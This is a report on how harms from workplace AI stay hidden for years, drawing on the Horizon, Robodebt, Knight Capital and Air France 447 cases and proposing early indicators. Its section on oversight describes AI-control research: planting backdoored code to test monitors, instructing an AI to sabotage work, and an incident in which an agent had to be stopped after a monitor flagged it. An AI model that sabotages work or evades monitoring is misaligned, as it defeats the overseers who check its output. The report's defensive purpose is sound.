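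The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. By then it had claimed over $1.7 billion in unlawful debts, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its *Report*, with 57 recommendations, in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

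Officials could have exposed the inaccuracy before sending most of the notices by checking a small random sample of debts against payslips. If they had checked 200 and found 40 wrong (an invented result), they could have been fairly confident that between 15% and 26% of all the debts were wrong. A sample couldn't have settled whether the method was legal, but lawyers could have answered that without waiting for data.

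Robodebt is only a partial example of a slow harm. The method was unlawful from the start, and the people who received false notices felt the damage at once. Robodebt resembles a loss of oversight capacity more than a latent error, because automation replaced much of the checking that staff used to do before the government demanded money. The harm was slow to appear mainly in the government's accounts, where the expected savings came first and the refunds came years later.

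### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker whose automated router sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the American stock market regulator, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

The router could split a large order into many small ones. An old function called Power Peg did this, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely.

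The router was a success by volume, handling about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The fault did not affect any output metric for seven years because nothing activated the old code.

In July 2012, Knight installed a new function that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

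The first signs of trouble were 97 automatic emails that Knight's system sent staff between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30. They mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. While trying to stop the trades, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which reactivated Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million.

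The loss came seven years after the untested change, but only about two hours passed between the first email and the end of the faulty trading. The SEC identified several checks that could have prevented the loss or caught it sooner. Testing Power Peg after the 2005 change could have revealed the fault. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and an automatic comparison of orders entering and leaving the router could have detected the excess orders.

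This is the clearest latent error of the four cases. It also involved some loss of oversight capacity, since the attempted repair suggests that the people responding didn't understand how the old and new code interacted.

Knight had also missed a chance to learn from a smaller failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders.

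### Air France 447

Air France received its first Airbus A330s in December 2001. On a long flight, the autopilot does most of the flying. The aircraft's computers normally prevent a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of an A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. While the captain was resting, one of the two copilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that the original fault had affected the speed displays for about a minute at most. In a simulation without the copilot's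 inputs, the aircraft's altitude changed little.

Until then, the industry had judged such sensor failures largely by how the flights ended. Airbus had a procedure for crews who lost their speed readings. As long as no aircraft strayed far from its path, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators considered the risk under control.

Two sets of warnings preceded the crash. In 2006, an internal Air France review found weak flying skills among some long-haul pilots and a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. Between May 2008 and March 2009, the airline's pilots reported nine cases of unreliable speed readings. After the crash, Air France searched its flight data and found six more that pilots hadn't reported in the same way.

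Engineers took the sensor problem seriously. Airbus told the European regulator in December 2008 that it knew of 17 cases since 2003, nine of them from 2008. The regulator decided not to make airlines replace the sensors. Air France chose to replace them anyway, but it modified its first aircraft two days before the crash, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old sensors.

Far less attention went to how pilots responded. After the crash, BEA studied 13 earlier cases from five airlines and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure. All 13 flights had ended safely, so they would count as successes if judged only by outcome.

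If those crews were typical, the true share who would apply the procedure was probably below a quarter. No single airline supplied more than four of the cases, so seeing how consistent the pattern was required combining the airlines' records. A crew that didn't apply the procedure may still have been able to, since some pilots thought it was unnecessary. Airbus had also told Air France that the emergency steps applied only when safety was at risk, and Airbus believed that it wasn't at risk in cruise. Still, the count would have been a good reason to test crews.

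The most useful test would have been a simulator session in which speed readings were lost unexpectedly at high altitude. The copilots had practised the procedure only at low altitude, in an exercise that pilots expected. The crash came about seven and a half years after Air France's first A330 and about three years after the internal review.

The crash shows pilots performing poorly without automation, but it is weaker evidence that automation had eroded their skills. The copilots had never trained in manual flying at high altitude, so they may never have had that skill. The crew's failure to recognise the stall fits the simulator evidence that automation weakens pilots' reasoning more than their control of the aircraft, although the copilot's handling was also poor.

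The aircraft's design also contributed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning could start again. This might have confused even better-trained pilots.

### How long the delays lasted

| Case | Start | First clear warning | Recognition | Delay from start | Delay from warning | Closest slow harm |
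|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999, installation began | Early 2000s, managers' complaints | December 2019, court judgment | About 20 years | More than 15 years | Latent error |
| Robodebt | 2015, scheme began | Before launch, legal doubts | November 2019, averaging alone ended | More than 4 years | More than 4 years | Loss of oversight capacity (partial fit) |
| Knight Capital | 2005, untested change | 8:01 a.m., 1 August 2012, emails | The same morning | 7 years | About 2 hours | Latent error |
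| Air France 447 | December 2001, first A330s | 2006, internal review | June 2009, crash | About 7.5 years | About 3 years | Loss of skill (partial fit) |

These dates involve some judgment. The Air France delay would be about three years longer if it ended with BEA's final report in July 2012, and the Robodebt delay would roughly double if it ended with the Royal Commission.

Only Knight's fault stayed completely hidden until it did damage. In the other cases, waiting longer before judging the system wouldn't have helped much. The Post Office used Horizon for two decades, and another annual review of whether the accounts balanced would have been no more informative than the last. It needed to investigate the complaints and measure something else. A longer evaluation period is useful only if the organisation also measures the right things.

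### Complaints, costs and checks

The Post Office treated complaints about Horizon as evidence of user error or dishonesty. Under Robodebt, people who received a notice also bore the burden of showing that they didn't owe the money. An employer could easily make a similar mistake with AI by assuming that staff who complain about wrong answers are asking the wrong questions.

Air France and Airbus made the opposite mistake. They treated losses of airspeed readings mainly as an equipment fault and gave too little attention to what the crews did. In both cases, people settled on an explanation early and then collected evidence about only one part of the problem.

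The people who benefited from a decision were often not the people it later harmed. Subpostmasters paid for Horizon's errors, and welfare recipients paid for Robodebt's until the government had to return the money. At Knight, retesting an unused function in 2005 would have taken time that year, but the benefit would have come seven years later. Nobody had clear responsibility for old code that remained on the servers. The SEC order doesn't explain why Knight skipped the test, so it doesn't establish that short-term targets caused the failure.

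Independent checking was weak in different ways. The Post Office investigated its own managers and brought many of the prosecutions itself. Knight let one technician install the code without anyone else checking it. French regulators inspected only about one in every 4,000 Air France flights, and BEA notes that crews generally knew what inspectors expected and behaved accordingly.

Robodebt had outside checks, including lawyers, a tribunal, an ombudsman and the information commissioner. A summary from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes them as checks that might have prevented the scheme from continuing "but did not or could not". An organisation that uses AI therefore needs an independent reviewer who can make somebody respond and, if necessary, stop the system.

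### Why four failures can't show how common failure is

Investigators studied these systems because they failed. Many other accounting systems, trading programs and aircraft may have had similar weaknesses but never caused a disaster that prompted an official investigation. The four cases therefore show that harm can stay hidden or go unrecognised for years, but not how often this happens.

Warning signs also look more reliable after a failure than they did at the time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deployments eventually fail badly, and that staff complained early about all 20 but also about 300 of the 980 that turned out fine. An early complaint would then raise the chance of failure from 2% to about 6%. That is enough to justify a cheap investigation, but not to assume that every deployment with complaints is another Horizon.

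The technology differs too. Horizon, Robodebt and Knight's router followed rules written by programmers, so an investigator could in principle trace a wrong result to a particular rule. A generative AI system can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. A replacement could remove an old fault before it does any damage, or introduce a new one after the employer has finished testing. The lengths of these four delays are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI fault would stay hidden. The lessons about handling complaints and checking results are more likely to apply to AI, because they depend less on how the software works.

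Official reports probably miss many slow harms as well. Each of these four failures led to a court case, a public inquiry, a sudden financial loss or a crash. A company whose staff gradually get worse at checking contracts may lose only a little money each year, and nobody would open an inquiry into that.

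## Could the long run be better than the first year suggests?

A company that spends its first year with AI retraining staff and reorganising their work pays the costs early and gets most of the benefit later. A one-year evaluation would then make AI look worse than it is. Some slow harms may also matter less than they seem to if AI makes a lost skill unnecessary or eventually repairs its own bad code.

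### The productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this is normal for technologies with many uses, such as electricity, computers and AI. To benefit from them, companies have to make investments that accounts and official statistics mostly leave out. A shop that moves online, for example, has to write new procedures and teach its customers to order from a website. Staff doing this can't fill orders at the same time, so the shop seems less productive. Later, the investment pays off and the shop looks more productive than it really is, because the investment was never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

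The firm in this invented example has 100 staff, who each produce one unit a year before it adopts AI.

| Year (illustrative) | Staff reorganising the work | Output per person doing ordinary work | Measured output | Output if reorganisation counts, at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.05 | 96.6 | 105 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.10 | 105.6 | 110 |
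| 4 | 0 | 1.15 | 115 | 115 |

Measured output is down 10% after a year, and a manager with an annual target might cancel the project. It takes until the fourth year for total output since adoption to overtake what the firm would have produced without AI. By then the firm looks 15% more productive, but that figure doesn't count the 22 person-years of reorganisation that produced the gain.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors derive a similar result for growth rates across a whole economy:

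true growth − measured growth = hidden investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Suppose each dollar of recorded investment comes with $3 of hidden investment, and recorded investment is 1% of output. If investment grows by 20% a year and the stock of capital by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points. If investment growth then slows to 5% while capital still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.15 points. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate.

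The dip can last a long time. Electricity took about a generation to transform manufacturing, because factories had to change their layout to use it well. For computers, a later version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimates that American productivity was 11.3% higher than official figures showed at the end of 2004, and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. These estimates rely on stock prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets can explain, the method attributes much of the difference to hidden investment, so it overstates that investment if investors are too optimistic. The same version describes the effects of AI on measured productivity as "small but growing".

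### Is AI following the curve?

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the average of 2.2% a year that the Bureau had estimated for the current business cycle, so there is no sign of a surge. The economy could be in the dip of a J-curve, or AI might not have had much effect yet, and we can't tell which from a national average.

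Surveys of companies are more informative. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms, which estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average. The gain was 5.9 percentage points larger for each extra percentage point that firms spent on training. This supports the idea that AI raises productivity more when firms also train their staff, although firms that spend more on training may also be better managed. In another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on their productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

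Companies can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result. A company that says its returns are still to come should be able to point to the training or reorganisation it has paid for. If it bought licences and changed nothing else, it has no hidden investment that could produce returns later.

The J-curve also gives no reason to expect a second, larger gain just because the first one came quickly. In *Generative AI at Work*, support workers resolved more issues soon after they got their AI assistant, with no dip on that measure, though their employer may still have had reorganisation costs elsewhere.

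### When a lost skill doesn't matter

Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and their bridges have not become worse as a result. If a machine does a task better than people and rarely fails, paying staff to stay good at that task may waste money.

Human involvement can make results worse than AI would achieve alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that when AI was better at a task than people, the two together usually did worse than AI alone. In one trial, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without AI and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Most of the 106 experiments used simpler systems than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, an employer can't assume that adding a person makes a capable AI safer or more accurate.

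The record of earlier technologies is also fairly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Two other reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but hardly anyone now thinks people would be better off without writing. A well-known finding that people remember less when they expect to look something up later has partly failed to replicate.

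Some evidence points the other way, including the simulator study of airline pilots. Habitual users of satellite navigation also had worse spatial memory, which declined more steeply over three years.

It is also unclear how much the reassuring studies apply to AI at work. The research on older adults concerns general mental decline, not the ability to do a particular job, and people whose memory is failing may stop using computers. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user seldom needs to check the arithmetic. Generative AI makes more mistakes, and it can take over the reasoning and writing that earlier tools left to people. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that this might make its effects different. The older evidence is a good reason not to assume that every lost skill is a harm, but it is a weaker guide to the skills people need to check the AI.

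### What a human fallback is worth

The model in *Managing the Human Fallback* helps to separate a better AI from a more dependable one. Singh and colleagues imagine a firm that employs someone less capable than its AI over two periods. Involving this worker lowers output now, but it maintains a skill that the firm will need whenever it can't use the AI. In the second period, if the worker can't change employers, the firm leaves everything to the AI while it works. Expected output is then

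(1 − π)α + πs

where π is the chance that the AI can't be used, α is what it produces when it works, and s is what the worker produces alone. An extra unit of skill is worth π, whatever the value of α. In this version of the model, a more capable AI therefore doesn't make the worker's skill any less valuable. A more reliable AI does.

But a more reliable AI also gives the worker less practice, as Bainbridge argued. To keep the worker's skill constant, the firm must involve them in a share of the work equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ is the rate at which it grows through involvement, and π is the share of the time the AI fails. With values from one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the worker must be involved in 60% of the work if the AI fails 40% of the time and 86% if it fails 10% of the time.

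The AI's capability matters once workers can change jobs. Firms in the model pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for staff by offering work that builds skill, and a more capable AI gives people more to learn. Competition for staff can also shift a firm's investment from its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to the standard it needs for a fallback, to more skilled workers, who gain more from each improvement.

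Worker mobility can also discourage firms from investing in skills, because a competitor may hire the people they have trained. In one numerical example, a firm that kept its workers fully involved earned about 3.6% less than an identical rival that didn't involve its workers at all and later benefited from the first firm's efforts. A skill could therefore look like a bad investment to each employer even though the industry still needs it.

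The model is not based on data, and it probably undervalues skill. It assumes that if someone less capable than the AI intervenes while it is working, its output can only fall. In practice, a weaker reviewer may still catch some of the AI's mistakes.

### Comparing the cost of practice with the cost of failure

A company can make a rough version of this calculation for itself:

expected yearly loss = chance that the AI is unavailable × extra cost of an unskilled fallback

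An employer can then compare the loss with the yearly cost of keeping staff in practice. Suppose an insurer has 50 claims handlers who each work without AI for two hours a month, at a cost of $60 an hour. This practice would cost $72,000 a year. All the figures here are invented, and the comparison assumes that practice would prevent the whole loss.

| Chance of a serious outage each year (illustrative) | Extra cost if staff are out of practice | Expected yearly loss | Cost of practice | Cheaper choice |
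|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | $72,000 | Practise |
| 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | $72,000 | Let the skill go |
| 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $72,000 | Practise |

With an extra cost of $2 million, practice is worth paying for only if the chance of an outage is above 3.6%. But that cost may not stay at $2 million. If outages become rarer but staff are less prepared for each one, the expected loss could stay the same, as it does between the top and bottom rows.

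A second AI supplier might be a cheaper fallback than human practice. If each supplier has a 5% chance of being down when the insurer needs it, and the outages are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25% and the expected loss is only $5,000. But both could fail together if they use the same data centre or if a claim is too unusual for either.

The comparison also leaves out everyday checking for AI mistakes, such as wrongly settled claims, which may be less obvious than an outage. If practised handlers catch an extra $40,000 of these mistakes a year, practice is worth $80,000 in the middle row and the insurer should pay for it.

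### Can better models repair old code?

Technical debt might also matter less than it seems to, because better AI models could make it cheaper to repair. Suppose a shortcut would take 10 hours to fix today but only 2.5 hours with the AI available in two years. If the shortcut wastes one hour a year until then, waiting costs 4.5 hours in total and is the better choice. If it wastes five hours a year, waiting costs 12.5 hours. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

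This argument is plausible because AI is already finding faults that people left in old software. The evidence on repairs is more mixed, since the AI tools that Liu and colleagues studied were better at tidying code than at making it secure, though later models may do better.

The argument also assumes that somebody knows the debt is there, or that the AI can find it and identify it as a mistake. An AI could easily detect that an online shop calculates sales tax in five places and that the refund calculation uses a different rate. But the code alone may not show whether the different rate is an error or a deliberate rule for purchases made before the tax changed. If nobody at the company remembers the reason or wrote it down, a better model might confidently change code that was correct.

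Some damage also outlasts the fault. Correcting Horizon's software didn't return the money that subpostmasters had paid to cover false shortfalls.

### How to tell a J-curve from a slow harm

The J-curve predicts that measured results will start badly and improve. A slow harm can produce the opposite pattern, as in the models where output rises and later falls below its original level. In both cases, the accounts leave out a stock that the company will need later, which is growing in the J-curve and shrinking under a slow harm.

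| Observation | J-curve | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|
| Measured output in the first year | Flat or lower | Often higher |
| Spending on training and reorganisation | High at first, then lower | No particular pattern |
| Output in later years, compared with similar teams without AI | Rises | Levels off or falls |
| Repairs to work finished in the first year | No reason to increase | May keep increasing for years |
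| Staff performance when the AI is unavailable | No reason to decline | Declines, if staff are losing skill |

Output alone may not reveal deskilling, because gains from reorganisation can hide it. If reorganisation raises output by 15% and deskilling lowers it by 5%, output still rises and the company may never notice the loss. Repairs and performance during outages are better evidence, because the J-curve gives no reason to expect either to get worse.

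If output keeps rising while staff perform worse without the AI, the skill they are losing may be obsolete. To find out, the company would need to know how often the AI fails, how much damage each failure does, and whether staff still notice its mistakes. If failures are rare and do little damage, and staff still notice mistakes, the company can reasonably stop maintaining the skill.

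## Which indicators would show slow harm earlier?

An employer can directly test how well staff work without AI and what reviewers miss, before an outage or a customer's complaint exposes a problem. Either test could reveal a decline within months. Airports have long used fake threats to test baggage screeners in this way. Faults in finished work take longer to count, but comparing work of the same age gives an earlier warning than an annual total. For AI at work, most of these indicators are still proposals.

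| Slow harm | Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Unaided score | Tasks completed correctly with the AI off ÷ tasks attempted |
| Latent errors | Rework share at 30, 90 or 365 days | Items corrected within that time ÷ items finished at least that long ago |
| Latent errors | Fault survival | Introduced faults still present ÷ introduced faults tracked |
| Latent errors | Faults by quarter | Faults found so far in a quarter's work ÷ items made that quarter |
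| Loss of oversight capacity | Seeded-error catch rate | Seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors reviewed |
| Loss of oversight capacity | Review time | Minutes spent reviewing ÷ items reviewed |
| Loss of oversight capacity | Share approved unchanged | Outputs approved without an edit ÷ outputs reviewed |
| Loss of oversight capacity | Time to notice | Time somebody notices a fault − time it entered use |
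| Loss of oversight capacity | Time to restore service | Time the service works again − time it failed, with the AI off |

### Testing skill with the AI off

To measure unaided performance, an employer can take finished tasks with known answers from its files and give each person one or two every six months. The tasks should rotate so that nobody can memorise the answers. The first round has to happen before deployment to provide a baseline for later scores.

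The test should record time as well as accuracy. Singh and colleagues define skill as the share of a standard workload that someone completes correctly in a given period without AI. By that definition, a programmer who still gets every answer right but takes twice as long has lost skill. Some tasks should also test whether people notice problems, since the airline pilots in the simulator struggled more with noticing them than with handling the controls.

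A fall should cause concern if it is larger than the usual variation between rounds, or if it continues for two rounds. A fall matters most in the skills staff need to check the AI or take over from it.

Scores can also change for other reasons. New recruits may pull down the average, so the employer should compare the same people over time. Staff may practise the week before a test and hide a decline. A manager could raise the score by choosing easier tasks, unless someone picks the tasks for every round before deployment and assigns them to rounds at random.

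A cheaper method is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Singh and colleagues list this among the ways institutions keep workers involved, along with requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before granting access to AI. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. If the employer keeps these first answers, each one is a small test of skill. But people may try less hard when they know the AI's answer is coming.

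### Comparing work of the same age

The rework share is the proportion of finished items that somebody later had to correct. Thirty days is long enough to catch obvious mistakes, but a fault in an annual tax calculation may take the full 365 days to show up. Staff have to link each correction to the original item, which is fairly easy in software because the version history records every change. A share higher than that of pre-AI work at the same age is the warning sign.

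A low share can mean that nobody has looked. A team can also make its figures look better by recording a correction as a new feature, or by waiting until day 31 to make it. Using three periods makes delaying corrections less useful.

Fault survival is the share of faults of known kinds that remain in the work after a fixed time, such as 90 days. Liu and colleagues traced issues in AI-written code by searching for the same warning in similar surrounding code, even if the file had been renamed. A company could use the same method to measure fault survival and investigate if the share rose.

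The matching is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that 6 of the 45 labelled as surviving were gone, while 9 of the 54 labelled as gone were still there. If the whole dataset has the same error rates, about 33% of the issues survived, rather than the published 22.7%. The sample is too small for a firm correction, but the difference is large enough that a company should check its own tool by hand too. Developers can also tell a checker to ignore a line, which removes the warning but leaves the fault.

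Grouping faults by the quarter when the work was done avoids a common mistake. In a hypothetical example, a company starts using AI in its second quarter.

| Work made in (illustrative) | Faults found per 1,000 items after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1, before AI | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Quarter 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Not yet known |
| Quarter 3 | 5 | 10 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
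| Quarter 4 | 6 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Reading down the columns shows that quality has fallen, since newer work has more faults at the same age. A manager who took only the latest figure for each quarter would see 11, 12, 10 and 6, and might conclude that quality had nearly doubled. Insurers lay out their claims in much the same way, because they also have to judge recent business before all the claims on it have come in.

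This table can mislead if the company starts searching harder for bugs. An AI tool that finds hundreds of old bugs will raise the count for every quarter at once, so a sudden jump in all the rows probably reflects the extra searching. The table can also mislead if the company splits work into smaller items, which lowers the number of bugs per item without removing any bugs.

Automatic checkers such as SonarQube, which Ehsani and colleagues found in common use, can supply some of the data. Because there is no standard measure to compare against, a company would have to compare new work mainly with its own earlier work.

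### Fake bombs in real luggage

A seeded-error test places known errors in the work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. These fake threats usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed.

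Real bombs are so rare that baggage screeners would get almost no practice or feedback from real threats alone. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the fake threats projected into X-ray images are meant to give screeners practice and feedback, and to measure their performance.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more of the real items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half for each standard deviation (a typical difference between screeners) in the fake-threat score.

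However, screeners caught a higher share of the fake threats than of the real ones (79% on average), so a company shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch 90% of seeded errors also catch 90% of real ones. The catch rate for seeded errors is more useful for tracking changes over time.

Even a change over time can be hard to interpret. The airport's average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average approaches 90%. They also cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may make the tests less effective.

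The airport system also couldn't measure false alarms properly, so a screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score. An employer should therefore include some items it knows are sound and record how many of them reviewers reject.

### Does seeding errors improve checking?

The airport study shows that the scores predict detection, but not that fake threats make screeners better. Some laboratory evidence suggests they could. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real searches contained a T. When the researchers added 50 searches with a known T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the real searches, with hardly any false alarms.

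Another experiment used two targets, T and O. The benefit was larger for the target that appeared more often in the added searches. Eye tracking suggested that people looked more readily at shapes resembling that target, rather than examining more of the screen. The improvement seemed to come from targets appearing more common, since feedback alone didn't explain it.

The added searches raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%, a much larger increase than airports use, and finding a letter is far simpler than finding a legal or programming mistake. Still, the result suggests that a company that seeds only spelling mistakes may train its reviewers to find spelling mistakes. It would do better to seed serious faults that its reviewers have missed before. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends a large library of items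 that represent what screeners need to find.

Seeding can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see only projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. Frequent covert tests with real objects make screeners more likely to expect a real threat.

The scores are of little use unless someone collects and analyses them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that some American airports had failed to submit their results over several years, and that officials didn't systematically analyse test results for national trends. GAO attributed the missing data to incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading, problems a company could easily have too.

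### Who tests the people who check AI?

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose seeded-error tests for companies that use AI agents to develop AI. A tester would insert flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, and measure the share that both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers missed. The paper cites medical laboratories as another precedent, since American regulators make them analyse samples without telling them the known results.

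Outside testers have already tested some AI monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the staff who investigate what a monitor flags. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes close, but its subjects were paid participants approving an agent's actions. Reviewers who suspect a test may try harder, so the results would probably overstate how well they usually perform.

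In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest a test in which an AI follows instructions to sabotage work in a closed environment. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate because the environment has to resemble real work. They also propose recording the share of AI outputs that turn out to have defects, grouped by how much human checking each output received. This could show whether extra checking helps, but a company would have to compare similar outputs, because if the riskiest work gets the most checking, it may have the most defects even when the checking is good.

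For an ordinary company, the warning sign is that reviewers catch a smaller share of seeded errors over time, when the errors are of similar difficulty. Someone also needs to keep a list of the seeded errors and make sure none reaches a customer.

### Cheap signals from the logs

Most review software already records when someone opened an item, when they approved it and whether they changed anything. These records are easy to collect, but they don't show whether anyone caught a mistake.

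A drop in review time should cause concern if the items are still as long and difficult as before. Better tools may also reduce review time, however, and a reviewer who leaves a page open during lunch can inflate the recorded time. More detailed time tracking would help, although Chan and colleagues point out that it raises privacy problems.

Spending time on checks doesn't guarantee that they are good. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

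The share approved unchanged has a similar weakness. If reviewers edit an output only when they find an error, then

share approved unchanged = 1 − (error rate × share of errors caught)

If 5% of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 96% of outputs go through unchanged. That share rises to 98% if reviewers catch half as many errors or if the AI makes half as many. A rise alone therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless, but it is a reason to run a seeded-error test. Setting a target for the share of unchanged outputs would be useless, because reviewers could meet it with trivial edits such as changing a comma.

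### How long problems last

The average time to notice a fault leaves out every fault that nobody has noticed yet. It can also rise for a good reason, such as an audit that uncovers ten-year-old mistakes. A company should look at each fault's history and the number of old faults it finds, and worry if similar faults start taking longer to notice.

It also helps to split the delay, as Pistillo and colleagues do, into the time until a monitor flags a problem, the time until a person looks at it and the time until somebody fixes it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Faster monitoring would hardly have helped, because it took another 2.5 hours to stop the agent.

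The same measurements can reveal a backlog. If an incident creates 5,000 flags and reviewers can handle 50 a week, the last flag will wait almost two years. Closing flags without investigating them would make the backlog look smaller, so someone should recheck a sample of closed flags.

A company can measure time to restore service by breaking a copy of its system and asking the staff on duty to repair it with the AI off. The warning sign is similar repairs taking longer each year. A drill announced a month ahead, with the three most experienced engineers in the room, will underestimate how long a real repair would take.

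### Sense, contain, recover

Once an indicator has moved, someone has to respond. Ehsan and colleagues developed a framework with the cancer specialists they studied, in which staff sense a problem early, contain it and then recover the lost skill.

Early signs of slow harm include instant approvals, AI-written code merged without human edits, and decisions for which no colleague wrote a reason. Staff can contain the problem by reviewing the work with the AI off or requiring a second person to confirm it. To recover, they can practice regularly by hand, set aside some of the hours AI saves, and log human corrections that developers can use to improve the AI.

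These examples come from two workshops that applied the framework to invented scenarios.

| Signal | Containment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician instantly approves a borderline treatment plan | A colleague reviews it with the AI off | Staff record the correction and ask another clinician for reasons |
| A plan has no written reason from a colleague | The system blocks it until a second clinician supplies one | The system saves the reviewer's name and reasons |
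| A developer merges AI-written code without edits | Two people review it with the AI off | The team logs the correction |
| Billing code lacks a test for negative amounts | A developer writes the test by hand | The team records the test and its author |

The recovery steps here are mostly records, which won't restore anyone's skill by themselves, so both groups added monthly practice without AI. The programmers also decided that people should keep writing important financial code, after imagining an AI-written tax calculation that passed its tests but rounded pennies the wrong way.

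One cancer doctor already used a personal version of the method, doing a review without AI after approving three cases in a row without proper thought. This rule requires almost no resources and no permission from management.

The evidence for the framework is thin. Seven people took part in the medical workshop and ten in the software one, and they described the results they expected rather than results they had seen. Ehsan and colleagues propose pilots that compare teams with and without the framework.

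Some participants also valued the logs as proof that the hospital or company still needed them, which gives staff a reason to overrule the AI more often than the work requires. Anyone who counts corrections should therefore also check whether a sample of them were right.

### A scorecard for 40 people

In a hypothetical example, a team of 40 software developers starts using a coding agent. Twice a year, each developer does two tasks without AI and reviews two code changes containing deliberately planted errors. Each round therefore gives 80 results for unaided work and 80 for review.

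| Indicator (illustrative) | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes merged per week | 100 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| Unaided score | 75% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Seeded errors caught | 80% | 73% | 60% | 50% |
| Average review time per change | 20 min | 15 min | 11 min | 9 min |
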